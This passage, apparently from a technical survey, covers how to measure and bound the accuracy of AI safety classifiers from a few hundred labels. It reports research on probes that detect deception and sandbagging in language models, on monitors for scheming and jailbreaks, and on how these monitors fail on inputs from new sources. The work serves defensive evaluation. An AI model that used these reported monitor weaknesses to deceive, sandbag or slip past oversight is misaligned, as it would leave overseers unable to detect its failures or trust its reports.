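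Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, used this approach for next-token prediction. They trained heavily compressed versions of GPT-2 on a large collection of web documents. Their best bound on next-token error for the 124-million-parameter version was 96.4%, compared with 99.99% for guessing. The compressed model often wrote ungrammatical text, and its validation loss was 10.5 bits per token. The ordinary model had a loss of 4.35, but its bound was vacuous. Lotfi, Kuang and Amos (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, treated tokens instead of documents as the data points. This gave non-vacuous bounds with much milder compression, for models as large as LLaMA2-70B. Neither result helps with 200 labels, because both depend on very large training sets.

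The closest work to the team's problem is on guard models. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) treats the original guard model as fixed and counts only the bits needed to store the adaptation. In the paper's smallest setting for Llama-Guard-3-8B, fine-tuning adjusts one number in each of 32 layers, and rounding reduces each number to 2 bits, for a total of 64. The usual method also stores a 16-bit scale for every layer, which adds 512 bits. Sharing one scale among all the layers cuts the total from 576 bits to 80.

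With no training errors and 200 labels, the formula gives an upper limit on the error rate of 88% at 576 bits and 29% at 80 bits. Lowering the limit to 5% at 80 bits would take about 1,400 labels, still with no training errors. Lamb and colleagues compared methods on five guard models, four benchmarks and two loss functions, and sharing the scale gave the tightest bound in all 40 combinations. The size of the adaptation mattered more than the size of the underlying model. Trying many versions loosens the bound only slightly, since recording which of 128 the team chose takes only 7 bits.

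The guarantee holds only if the original guard model was independent of the examples used to compute the bound. This is doubtful for public benchmarks, which may have been in the model's training data. The guarantee also applies only to the source those examples came from, so if the monitored chatbot or its users' prompts change, the team has to recompute the bound on new data.

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that even a standard low-rank adapter needs further compression to give a non-vacuous bound, and uses a version with as few as one trainable parameter. *Sharp Generalization Bounds for Foundation Models with Asymmetric Randomized Low-Rank Adapters* (2025) proves that the gap between training and true error scales as √(r/N), up to logarithmic factors, for adapters of rank r and N examples. A team can't use this rate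 to bound the gap for its own classifier without the constants.

### PAC-Bayes against a test set

A PAC-Bayes bound can be computed when all the data are used for training, so it should be most useful when data are scarce. Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues (2021) tested this in *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?*, using data sets of 30 to 60 examples. They generated 80,000 artificial classification tasks, each with a single input variable, and trained neural networks to turn a small data set into a classifier. Each network was trained to minimise the average value of one kind of bound, and the PAC-Bayes networks also learned their priors. This gave every method far more help than a real team would have. They then compared the bounds on 1,024 new tasks.

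The best PAC-Bayes bounds were slightly tighter than the Chernoff test-set bound, a common approximation to the binomial limit. The exact binomial limit, with 40% of the data used for training and 60% for testing, was tighter than all of them. But holding out that much data made the classifier worse, with roughly double the actual error of the PAC-Bayes classifier that used 40% of the data for its prior. Holding out a test set is therefore the better choice for getting the lowest guaranteed error, though a team may prefer to train on all its data if it wants the lowest actual error.

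Foong and colleagues also found a reason for the gap. They proved that a broad family of PAC-Bayes bounds can at best match the Chernoff bound when the posterior equals the prior, that is, when the data played no part in choosing the classifier. For 3 errors in 100 examples, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is 7.6% with the binomial bound, 9.1% with the Chernoff bound, and 12.8% with a standard PAC-Bayes bound, even when the divergence between posterior and prior is zero.

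The tasks were much simpler than detecting harmful transcripts, so the exact ranking may not carry over. Langford had earlier found the same ranking on real data sets of about 145 examples.

### Measures that only rank models

A bound that is far too high could still be useful if it rose and fell with the true error. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) tested this for more than 40 generalisation measures, which are quantities, such as weight norms, meant to predict how well a trained network does on new data. They trained over 10,000 convolutional networks with systematically varied settings. Some measures looked promising, but others failed surprisingly.

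Averages over many networks can hide failures. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) examined 24 measures separately under each kind of change to the training set-up, and found that every measure always predicted the wrong direction in at least one situation. But most measures correctly predicted the effect of adding training data.

In *Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile*, Zhang and Louis (2025) trained the same image classifier with two standard optimisers. The test error barely changed, but the path norm, a well-regarded measure based on the weights, fell from about 100,000 to about 0.1 at small sample sizes. A PAC-Bayes measure was steadier but gave nearly the same value on three data sets of very different difficulty. One bound did track difficulty. It uses the probability that random weights fit the training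 labels and ignores how the network was trained.

As Zhang and Louis summarise it, *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar et al., 2023) showed that no bound can be tight in every case for models with more parameters than examples. The probe illustrates the problem. If the labels were coin tosses, its true error would be 50%, so a valid 95% bound can be below 50% for at most 5% of the 2²⁰⁰ possible labellings, and choosing a prior means guessing which labellings those should be. For all the others, the bound must be 50% or more, even if the labels follow a rule that the probe has learned well.

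### When a bound is worth computing

For the 4,097-parameter probe, the test on 100 transcripts is the better choice. It gives an upper bound of 7.6% on the error, and none of the bounds above comes near that with 200 labels.

A generalisation bound can give a lower upper limit on the error rate than a test set if the team chooses among a few candidates that it listed in advance. Suppose it has 200 transcripts and the chosen prompt gets 3% of them wrong. If the team instead picks the prompt on 100 transcripts and tests it on the other 100, the upper limit is 7.6%, assuming the prompt also gets 3% of the test transcripts wrong. The Occam bound on all 200 gives 7.1% for five candidates and 8.1% for 20, and the two methods give the same limit at about nine. With no errors, they give the same limit at 20 candidates for any sample size.

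The case for using a bound is stronger when the data set is very small, because holding out half of the examples may leave too few to choose a prompt well. With 30 examples and five candidate prompts, a perfect score on all 30 limits the error to 14%, while a perfect score on 15 held-out examples limits it to 18%.

Unlike cross-validation, the Occam bound covers a prompt that someone rewrote by hand after reading all 200 transcripts, provided the team fixed its language-model prior beforehand. A short question that takes 17 nats to encode under the prior and makes 6 errors has an upper limit of about 16% on its error rate. For a 500-token policy at 2 nats per token, the bound adds more than 100 percentage points to the observed error rate, so it is uninformative. If the team wrote the original policy before seeing the transcripts, it can reduce this margin by conditioning the language model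 on that policy when computing the prior. Text repeated from the original then adds few nats, and the margin depends mainly on the changes.

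## Does measured accuracy carry over to inputs from other sources?

The intervals, criteria and bounds so far assume that new transcripts come from the same source P as the labelled ones. If the new transcripts come from another source Q, the error changes by R_Q(f) − R_P(f), and a sample from P alone cannot show how large that change is.

An invented case shows how a classifier can be perfect on P and fail elsewhere. Suppose red-teamers wrote all the harmful transcripts and ordinary customers produced all the harmless ones. Let h be +1 for harm and −1 for no harm, and let s be +1 for a red-teamer's style and −1 for a customer's. If style affects the activations twice as strongly as harm, each transcript becomes the pair (h, 2s). The smallest weights that give every harmful training transcript a score of 5 and every harmless one −5 are (1, 2), so

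score = h + 4s

| Transcript | In the labelled data? | Score | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, from a red-teamer | Yes | 5 | Yes |
| Harmless, from a customer | Yes | −5 | No |
| Harmful, from a customer | No | −3 | No |
| Harmless, from a red-teamer | No | 3 | Yes |

This probe would score 100% on a million more transcripts like the labelled ones. But it misses every harmful request from a customer, because it mostly detects who wrote the transcript.

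When the source changes, a safety classifier's error can rise by at most the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event. However, if another classifier can distinguish old transcripts from new ones 95% of the time, given equal numbers of each, this distance is at least 2 · 0.95 − 1 = 0.90, so the bound allows the safety classifier's accuracy to fall by 90 points or more.

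### Leaving out one data set at a time

*When Benchmarks Lie* tested classifiers on each of 18 public data sets after training them on the other 17 (leave-one-dataset-out evaluation). The data sets contain about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The attacks include plain requests for harmful content, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safety training) and prompt injections (instructions hidden in emails or other material that an AI agent reads). The main classifier was a logistic regression on 4,096 activations from Llama-3.1-8B, the same size as the team's probe.

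Five-fold cross-validation gave this classifier an AUC of 0.996, and held-out test sets from six of the data sets gave 0.997. Leaving out whole data sets gave 0.912. Three other language models showed a similar or larger gap:

| Language model | Cross-validation AUC | Leave-one-dataset-out AUC | Reported gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
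| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

(The rounded AUCs in the last row differ by 16.9 points, slightly more than the reported gap.)

The averages don't show how much the results differ between data sets. On one collection of prompt injections, accuracy was 94.5% on held-out examples and 69.1% when the whole collection was left out of training. On another, accuracy fell only from 97.9% to 96.7%. The results also depend on the language model. The Llama probe caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a set of injections hidden in tool results, while the probe on the smallest Qwen model caught none.

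Part of the gap in AUC may come from pooling the scores. Each left-out data set has its own classifier, so the pooled AUC compares harmful prompts scored by one classifier with harmless prompts scored by another, and their scales may differ. An AUC computed within a single data set avoids this problem. Across the six data sets that contain both classes, it ranged from 0.655 to 0.994, so the ranking was poor on at least some new sources even without pooling.

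Recognising which data set a prompt came from would be a very effective shortcut here, because many of the data sets contain only one kind of prompt. After one small collection was merged into a larger, similar one, six of the 17 data sets were entirely malicious and five entirely harmless. A separate classifier identified a prompt's data set with 96.6% accuracy, compared with 5.6% for guessing, using features from a sparse autoencoder. This is a network that rewrites activations as a longer list of features, most of which are zero for any given prompt. With the raw activations, accuracy was 89.1%.

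This shortcut was available, but that doesn't prove the classifier used it. In the paper, 14 of the 50 autoencoder features with the largest weights had weights that fell by at least half, or changed sign, when some data set was left out. Removing those 14 changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, and the paper doesn't claim that they cause the gap. Data sets with only one class don't fully explain the gap either, because accuracy still fell by an average of 12.5 points among five data sets with a real mixture of classes.

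The paper then tried seven remedies, six on Llama and one on Gemma:

| Remedy | Change in score on left-out data sets, in points |
|---|---|
| Training the model to hide which data set a prompt came from | +0.4 |
| Removing the 16 directions that best identify the data set | −1.75 |
| Weighting examples by the inverse of their data set's size | −1.0 |
| Weighting by the inverse square root of that size | −0.5 |
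| Balancing the categories of attack | −0.8 |
| Balancing harmful and harmless examples | 0.0 |
| Setting 22 unstable autoencoder features to zero (Gemma) | +0.7 |

None came close to closing the gap. Removing the 16 directions that identify data sets raised accuracy on one set of email attacks by 21.4 points but lowered it on InjecAgent by 34.4, probably because these directions overlap with those that identify attacks. They contained 9.2% of the norm of the attack classifier's weights, compared with 0.4% for random directions.

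Accuracy on a left-out data set is only an estimate of accuracy on future traffic, and it will be too high if the public data sets resemble each other more than they resemble what users send. About 10% of the prompts, all harmless, had exact copies in another data set, which made the test slightly easier. A fixed test set also can't measure how a classifier performs against people who adapt to it.

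### When recall falls to zero

A more dramatic failure comes from Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, who trained probes on one harmless and one harmful data set. The harmless one was Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions, and the harmful one was either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. On held-out examples from the same pair, accuracy was at least 98.8% for all seven language models. Wang and colleagues then tested the probes on Dolly, another harmless collection, and on two harmful ones, HarmBench and AdvBench. The table shows the results for two of the models:

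| Language model | Harmful training data | Same-source accuracy | Dolly prompts flagged | HarmBench prompts flagged | AdvBench prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | BeaverTailsEval | 100.0% | 20.8% | 16.5% | 21.7% |
| Gemma-3-27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 10.2% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.5% | 14.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 5.8% | 7.5% | 15.2% |

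The fall in accuracy is weaker evidence than it seems for Wang and colleagues' conclusion that probes learn superficial patterns instead of harmfulness. HarmBench and AdvBench contain only harmful prompts, so accuracy on them is recall at a single threshold. Young's new prompts, on which Qwen3Guard's accuracy fell to 33.8%, were also mostly harmful. In the invented case, the probe catches none of the harmful customer transcripts, but they all score −3 and the harmless ones score −5. Its AUC on customer transcripts is therefore 1, and moving the threshold to −4 would fix every error.

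The best threshold shifts between sources. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, it was 0.01 for some left-out data sets and 0.73 for another.

A shift that affects all new prompts equally can't explain the whole result, though. In 9 of the 14 combinations of language model and training set, the probe flagged a larger share of the harmless Dolly prompts than of the harmful HarmBench prompts. No threshold could produce this if the probe scored every harmful prompt above every harmless one. In the worst combination, 10.2% of Dolly prompts scored above every HarmBench prompt, so the AUC between the two collections was at most 0.898.

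The scores of the two collections could still have shifted by different amounts. In the invented case, harmless red-team transcripts score 3 and harmful customer transcripts score −3, even though the probe ranks the transcripts within each group correctly. Checking the ranking within HarmBench would require harmless prompts written in the same style.

Another experiment by Wang and colleagues comes closer to this. They had GPT-4o replace the dangerous words in harmful prompts but keep the sentence structure, so a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. Probes trained on the original prompts flagged between 63% and 92% of these harmless versions. When GPT-4o also rephrased the harmless versions of AdvBench and HarmBench, the probes classified 83% to 100% of them correctly. This is good evidence that sentence form strongly affects the scores. But the experiment again uses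 one threshold, so the harmful originals may still have scored higher than their harmless versions.

Wang and colleagues also trained naive Bayes classifiers, which use only the frequencies of words and short phrases. These reached 84% to 100% accuracy on the original sources, with most combinations above 95%. The probes may use different cues, but a score of 99% on such data is no evidence that they use anything more than word and phrase frequencies.

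The language models did much better than the probes when asked directly whether a prompt was harmful. Three of them flagged 96.5% to 99.8% of the AdvBench and HarmBench prompts and at most 0.2% of the harmless ones. AdvBench and HarmBench are public, so their prompts may have been in the models' training data, but the result suggests that the probes failed to use information that was available in the models.

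### Near-perfect deception probes

Research on deception has produced some of the narrowest intervals and some of the largest failures. Kumar measured an AUC of 0.998 for a probe on the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, with a 95% interval from 0.996 to 1.0. The interval came from resampling test examples of the same kind as the training examples, in which a system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) told the model to answer factual questions honestly or falsely. Kumar then tested the probes on two other kinds of deception, one involving role-play and the other statements that contradict the model's own beliefs:

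| Trained on | False answers | Role-play | Contradicted beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | 0.998 | 0.512 | 0.215 |
| Role-play | 0.874 | 0.982 | 0.854 |
| Contradicted beliefs | 0.327 | 0.488 | 1.00 |

Across the four sizes of Gemma 3, the AUC on a new kind of deception ranged from 0.147 to 0.874. An AUC of 0.147 means the probe usually gives honest answers higher deception scores than deceptive answers. Reversing its output would give 0.853, but the team would need labels from the new source to know to reverse it.

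Training on more varied data can improve accuracy on inputs that vary in the same way. Kumar added answers in four unusual styles to the training data and tested the probes on four other styles. The probes' mean AUC rose from about 0.92 to 0.98 at both sizes tested. The new styles were still paired with instructions to be honest or deceptive, so this is an easier change than a new kind of deception.

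*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) also reports uneven transfer across ten deception data sets. The baseline probe was trained to distinguish simple factual statements under an instruction to be honest from the same statements under an instruction to deceive. Its AUC on the ten data sets ranged from 0.374 to 0.984, with a mean of 0.689. Probes trained on part of each test data set reached an AUC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten.

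The wording of the two instructions explained about 71% of the variance in performance between probes. Natarajan and colleagues therefore wrote instructions for specific kinds of deception, such as concealment and bluffing. Choosing the best of these probes for each data set raised the mean AUC to 0.797. That figure is somewhat inflated, because they chose and scored each probe on the same labels. When they chose the best probe on one half of a data set, it was also the best on the other half 45% of the time. A single probe, chosen for its average performance on separate validation examples, reached only 0.721.

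The activations may contain a signal that would transfer even when the trained probe does not use it, as Yoo and Skapars (2026) found in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*. They trained a probe on role-play and tested it on three other data sets, two about insider trading and one about sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test). Its AUCs were 0.874, 0.706 and 0.606, while probes trained on the new data sets reached 0.869 to 0.950.

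Yoo and Skapars then restricted the role-play probe to a few principal components, the directions in which the training activations vary most. They chose 8 to 15 of the top 100 components using labels from the new data sets, but fitted the weights on role-play alone. This raised the two lowest AUCs to about 0.93 and 0.83. They could not have identified those components from the role-play labels, just as one cannot separate harm from style using the labelled data in the invented case. When a language model chose the components from descriptions of what they seemed to represent, without labels from the new data sets, the AUCs were 0.881 and 0.662.

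### What counts as a lie?

Deception is harder to label than most kinds of harm, because a false statement is a lie only if the speaker knows it is false. In Kumar's data, the model gave the correct answer in 29% to 41% of the examples labelled deceptive, even though it was instructed to lie. The probes separated these examples from honest ones as well as they separated real lies from honest ones, so they were probably detecting the instruction rather than the lie. Detecting the instruction is useful for some purposes, but if that is what a probe does, an AUC of 0.998 does not measure how well it detects lies.

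Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, tried to establish what a model believes by asking it a question neutrally and then again under pressure, for example in a role that gave it a reason to lie. If the answers conflicted, GPT-5 reviewed the case with full information about the correct answer. This review changed about 25% of the labels overall, and 46% in a setting that tested whether models judge a statement differently when they think it is their own.

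Hopkins and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 models as lie detectors, using rank-16 adapters and about 5,000 examples per run. AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie included in training but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds, barely better than the same model with a prompt. Sandbagging was nearly impossible to detect after training on other kinds of lie. One exception was a detector trained on models denying that they could draw with text characters, which also worked on models pretending to be bad at chess.

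Random labelling errors are unlikely to explain the weak transfer. In a balanced test set, they lower a good detector's AUC just as they lower its accuracy, so a measured AUC of 0.95 on the trained kinds of lie suggests at most about 5% of those labels were wrong at random. Systematic errors are a more serious possibility, because a detector can learn them. A model playing a company spokesperson may not represent its answers as lies, and one that changes its answer to agree with a user may have been unsure. If both cases are labelled as lies, the detector can score well by recognising role-play or agreement, which doesn't help it detect the other kinds of lie.

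### Flagging what looks unfamiliar

A detector could also treat unfamiliar inputs as a warning sign. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tests this idea with a benchmark called MOOD. Existing guard models have trained on so many kinds of harm that unseen ones are hard to find, so Feng and colleagues trained their own on 85,164 conversations that excluded seven kinds of failure. They then measured recall on those seven, with the threshold set to flag 1% of safe conversations from the original source.

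They combined the guard model's score with measures of how unusual a conversation is. One is the Mahalanobis distance,

D(a) = √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ))

where a is the conversation's activation vector, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the activations on safe training conversations. A deviation counts for more in a direction where those activations vary little. The other measure, perplexity, is high when a language model finds the text hard to predict.

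| Detector (Gemma 2 9B) | Original source | Jailbreaks | Scheming | Insecure code | Average of the seven new kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard model | 90.8% | 46.3% | 37.1% | 0.0% | 31.3% |
| With Mahalanobis distance | 91.3% | 64.7% | 47.7% | 1.8% | 38.1% |
| With both measures | 91.1% | 70.0% | 51.4% | 0.6% | 39.2% |

Feng and colleagues report that average recall rose from 38.8% to 44.8% with Mahalanobis distance, or to 45.7% with both measures. Those averages include harmful conversations from the original source. Without them, recall rose from 31% to 38% or 39% (last column), a similar gain. In another family of models, adding unusualness to a 1.5-billion-parameter guard model raised recall as much as making the guard model about 20 times larger.

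The detector also raises false alarms on safe inputs that are unfamiliar. With Mahalanobis distance, it flagged 98.4% of safe conversations translated into Swahili, although its false positive rate on the original source was 1%. The guard model alone flagged none. Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the data used to estimate μ and Σ cut the rate to 7.6% with almost no loss of recall. However, someone must first notice the new source and check that it is safe.

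### Why the number of sources sets the limit

Suppose a classifier's true accuracy varies from source to source with variance τ², and a team tests it on m examples from each of J sources. Let σ² be the variance of a single example's score within a source. If the sources are independent, the average accuracy has variance

τ²/J + σ²/(J · m)

Adding more examples from each source shrinks only the second term, so τ²/J remains even with unlimited examples from each source. This is the design effect again, with whole sources as the clusters. If all 300 of the team's transcripts come from one source, J = 1 and the data contain no information about τ.

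*When Benchmarks Lie* includes six entirely malicious data sets, with about 23,000 prompts in total. The Llama probe's recall on each, when that data set was left out of training, was 90.8%, 42.8%, 98.9%, 71.4%, 79.4% and 55.8%. The margin of error on overall recall is ±0.6 points if the prompts are treated as independent, but treating the six data sets as the sample gives a mean recall of 73% with a margin of ±22 points. A 95% prediction interval for recall on a seventh data set would run from 14% to the maximum of 100%. With this much variation between data sets, reducing the margin on the mean to ±5 points would take about 70 data sets.

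These margins assume a bell-shaped distribution, which is doubtful for six percentages, and the six classifiers share most of their training data. The margins are still far more realistic than the published interval for the pooled AUC, 0.911 to 0.915, which was calculated as if the prompts were independent.

The same method applies to the benefit of both unusualness measures in MOOD. The seven changes in recall range from −0.6 to 23.7 points and average 7.9. Treating the kinds of failure as the sample gives an interval for the average from −0.4 to 16.2 points, so new kinds of failure may not benefit on average.

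The number of sources limits confidence even if accuracy is not normally distributed across them. Suppose a team tests a fixed classifier on J sources, and a new source is equally likely to rank anywhere from worst to best among all J + 1. The chance that the new source ranks worst is 1/(J + 1). To be 95% confident that accuracy on the new source will be no lower than the worst result so far, the team needs at least 19 sources, however many examples each one has.

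Data sets with different names are not always independent. AdvBench and HarmBench both contain direct requests for harmful content, and their activations are similar. *When Benchmarks Lie* found an average accuracy of 71.1% on the two when it left out one at a time, but only 44.6% when it left out both together. The two data sets are therefore more like one source for estimating performance on a new category of attack.

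The sources would also have to be a fair sample of those the classifier's inputs will come from. Public benchmarks cover only the sources somebody chose to collect and publish, and no formula can correct for traffic unlike any of them.

### Predicting accuracy without labels

A team often has thousands of unlabelled transcripts from the new source. These show what the inputs look like, but the team can't work out the classifier's accuracy from them without further assumptions. A classifier that is right on 90% of the transcripts under one set of labels is right on 10% if every label is flipped, and the unlabelled transcripts are the same in both cases.

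Importance weighting assumes that a transcript would get the same label in either source. It gives each labelled test transcript x a weight w(x), which is how much more common such transcripts are in Q than in P, and averages the weighted errors. The team can estimate the weights by training a classifier to tell the two sources apart. If it trains on equal numbers from each and gives x a probability d(x) of coming from Q, then

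w(x) = d(x) / (1 − d(x))

The method also works only if every kind of transcript in Q occurs in P. In the invented case, harmful customer transcripts never occur in the labelled data, so no weighting can reveal that the probe misses them. Even if the sources overlap, a few transcripts may get most of the weight, which reduces the effective sample size, roughly (Σw)²/Σw². If 5 of 100 test transcripts have a weight of 10.5 and the other 95 have a weight of 0.5, the effective sample size is about 17.

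Another method uses the classifier's own confidence. If the probe gives "harmful" a probability p, its confidence in its answer is the larger of p and 1 − p, and its average confidence over the new transcripts estimates its accuracy. This works if the probabilities are still calibrated on the new source, meaning that the probe is right on about 90% of the transcripts where it is 90% confident. The invented probe is 95% confident when it misses a harmful customer transcript. On a set of customer transcripts that is half harmful, its average confidence would be 97%, but its accuracy would be 50%. The wide range of best thresholds in *When Benchmarks Lie* suggests that real probes can also lose their calibration.

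Agreement between classifiers is a third possible signal. If two classifiers both have accuracy a and make their errors independently, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

Solving for a gives

a = (1 + √(2 · agreement − 1)) / 2

if both do better than chance. Agreement of 90% would then imply an accuracy of 94.7%. The same agreement is equally compatible with an accuracy of 5.3%, and Kumar's probes show that a classifier can do worse than chance on a new source. With three classifiers, the three pairwise agreement rates are enough to estimate three different accuracies, but the errors must still be independent.

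Independence is hard to achieve because classifiers trained on the same data tend to learn the same shortcuts. Two probes that both rely on style would agree on every customer transcript while missing all the harmful ones. Feng and colleagues tried a related idea, taking the highest score from five guard models and hoping the models would disagree on unfamiliar conversations. Average recall was slightly lower than with one guard model because the five models' outputs were highly correlated.

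A team with several labelled sources could avoid the independence assumption by measuring how accuracy varies with agreement from source to source. It would then have to assume that the new source follows the same pattern, and it would have only one data point per labelled source for estimating that pattern.

Disagreement between two classifiers is more informative than agreement, because when they give different answers to a yes-or-no question, one of them must be wrong. If they disagree on 20% of the new transcripts, their error rates add up to at least 20%, so at least one of them is wrong on 10% or more. This holds wherever the transcripts come from and however correlated the classifiers' errors are, though the 20% is subject to sampling error.

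## How should a few hundred labels be spent and the result reported?

The team used 200 transcripts for training and 100 for testing without first working out what the test had to show. It is better to start with the decision that depends on the result, then work out how many labels it requires.

### From a decision to a sample size

Suppose the team wants to use the probe as a first filter that passes flagged transcripts to a slower, more accurate classifier. The second classifier can process about a tenth of the traffic, so the probe's false positive rate must be at most 10%. The team also wants the probe to catch at least 85% of harmful transcripts. It will deploy the probe if the one-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson limits meet both requirements. The table gives the smallest test that can do so for each number of errors:

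| Errors in the test | Harmful transcripts needed to show a true positive rate of 85% | Harmless transcripts needed to show a false positive rate of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 | 29 |
| 1 | 30 | 46 |
| 2 | 40 | 61 |
| 3 | 50 | 76 |
| 4 | 59 | 89 |

Suppose the probe's true rates are 96% of harmful transcripts caught and 2% of harmless ones flagged. On 50 transcripts of each kind, it meets both requirements if it has at most three misses and one false alarm, and the chance of that is 63%. With 59 harmful and 61 harmless transcripts, the chance of meeting both is 80%, so the team should have kept 120 transcripts for the test.

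If flags went directly to a person, the test would need about 3,000 harmless transcripts, as calculated earlier, which is far more than 300 labels can cover.

### Comparing two classifiers with 20 labels

Miller's sample-size formula can be turned round to give the smallest true difference that a paired test has an 80% chance of detecting:

δ = (1.96 + 0.84) · √(V/n)

Here V is the variance of the paired differences. If two classifiers disagree on 10% of transcripts, 100 test transcripts can detect a difference in accuracy of at least about 8.5 points, which requires one classifier to be right in more than 90% of the disagreements. If they disagree on 5%, 100 transcripts are too few to detect even the largest possible difference.

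The team needs far fewer labels if it labels only transcripts on which the two classifiers disagree, since the others don't help show which is more accurate. It can run both classifiers on thousands of unlabelled transcripts and label a random sample of the disagreements. Suppose the classifiers disagree on 5% of transcripts and one is 3 percentage points more accurate, which means it is right on 80% of the disagreements. With 20 labelled disagreements, there is an 80% chance that it is right on at least 15, which is enough to reject equal accuracy at the 5% level. A random test set would need about 430 labels for the same power. The 20 labels can show which classifier is better, but not how accurate either one is.

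A prompted judge may also give different answers to the same transcript. Miller recommends averaging several answers, which takes compute but no labels. In an example with 198 questions, going from one answer to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. (With the corrected variance of 1/12, the figures are 12.8 and 6.8.)

### Fifty more labels for training or for testing?

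A learning curve shows how a classifier's true error falls as its training set grows. Suppose the probe's curve is

error = 1% + 28.3%/√n

for n training transcripts, which gives 3% at n = 200. The table compares four ways to divide 300 transcripts. The last column is the one-sided 95% upper limit on the error rate, averaged over repeated test sets.

| Training | Test | True error | Average upper limit |
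|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 50 | 2.8% | 10.1% |
| 200 | 100 | 3.0% | 7.5% |
| 150 | 150 | 3.3% | 6.8% |
| 100 | 200 | 3.8% | 6.9% |

Moving 50 transcripts from testing to training would lower the probe's true error by 0.2 points but raise the limit by 2.6 points. If the team labeled 50 more transcripts instead, adding them to the training set would lower the true error to 2.8% and the average limit to 7.2%, while adding them to the test set would lower the average limit to 6.4%. But only the training labels would help the probe catch more harm, so once the test set is large enough for the decision, further labels should go to training.

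The team can estimate its own learning curve by fitting the probe to random subsets of 50, 100 and 150 training transcripts and scoring each fit on the training transcripts left out. The estimate will be rough, because differences of a few tenths of a point are smaller than the noise in 200 labels, but it can still show whether the curve is steep or nearly flat.

A team can borrow training transcripts from existing rules, because only the test transcripts have to represent the source. Balashankar and colleagues took five examples of a new rule and added the 100 most similar examples from existing rules. For threats in online comments, the added examples raised the AUC from 0.76 to about 0.9. In a second task, on moral judgements, adding 100 random examples hardly helped. The gains diminished beyond 100 borrowed examples.

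### Choosing which transcripts to label

If the probe has already scored a large pool of transcripts, the team can use the scores to decide which ones to label. In stratified sampling, it divides the pool into groups, or strata, by score and labels a random sample from each. If stratum k holds a share wₖ of the pool and the probe gets a share eₖ of its sample wrong, the estimated error is

Σ wₖ · eₖ

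This estimate is right on average however many labels each stratum gets. Its variance is lowest when the number of labels in stratum k is proportional to wₖ · √(eₖ(1 − eₖ)), where eₖ is the stratum's true error rate, which the team has to guess beforehand.

Importance-weighted active testing chooses transcripts one at a time. It draws transcript i from a pool of N with probability qᵢ and divides by that probability to undo the uneven sampling:

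estimated error = (1/n) · Σ errorᵢ / (N · qᵢ)

where errorᵢ is 1 if the probe got the transcript wrong and 0 otherwise. The best qᵢ is proportional to the square root of the chance of an error. The team can update its guesses as labels come in, provided it records the probability in force at each draw and never lets one fall to zero.

Suppose the probe is unsure about 10% of the pool and gets 21% of those transcripts wrong, but only 1% of the rest, so its overall error is 3%. With 100 labels, the methods compare as follows:

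| Method | Labels from the unsure 10% | Equivalent number of random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | about 10 | 100 |
| Strata, in proportion to size | 10 | 114 |
| Strata, best allocation | 31 | 171 |
| Importance-weighted draws | about 34 | 166 |

These savings depend on the probe being less confident where it makes errors. If all its errors were confident ones, the same importance weights would give a variance 37% higher than that of a random sample. This is a danger for safety classifiers, which can be confidently wrong about an unfamiliar style. Binomial intervals also don't apply to a weighted error rate. A safe alternative is to calculate an upper limit for each stratum, dividing the 5% risk among the strata, and combine the limits using the weights wₖ.

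### Adding thousands of labels from a judge

A prompted judge can label thousands of transcripts that nobody has time to read. Suppose the team has human labels for m = 100 random transcripts, and judge labels for those 100 and for n = 2,000 more from the same source. For each transcript, let y be 1 if the human label shows that the probe was wrong and 0 otherwise, and let ŷ be 1 if the judge disagrees with the probe and 0 otherwise. The probe's error rate is the average of y, but for most transcripts the team only has ŷ.

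Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare several corrections. The oldest is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, from 1978. It uses the judge's sensitivity q₁ (how often ŷ is 1 when y is 1) and specificity q₀ (how often ŷ is 0 when y is 0):

error = (p̂ + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

where p̂ is the average of ŷ over the 2,000 transcripts. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) instead subtracts the judge's average mistake on the human-labelled transcripts:

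error = p̂ − average of (ŷ − y)

A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human labels and adds a weighted adjustment:

error = ȳ + λ · (p̂ − p̂ₘ)

Here ȳ and p̂ₘ are the averages of y and ŷ over the 100 human-labelled transcripts. Setting λ to 0 ignores the judge, and setting it to 1 gives PPI. The best λ is n/(n + m) times the covariance of y and ŷ divided by the variance of ŷ.

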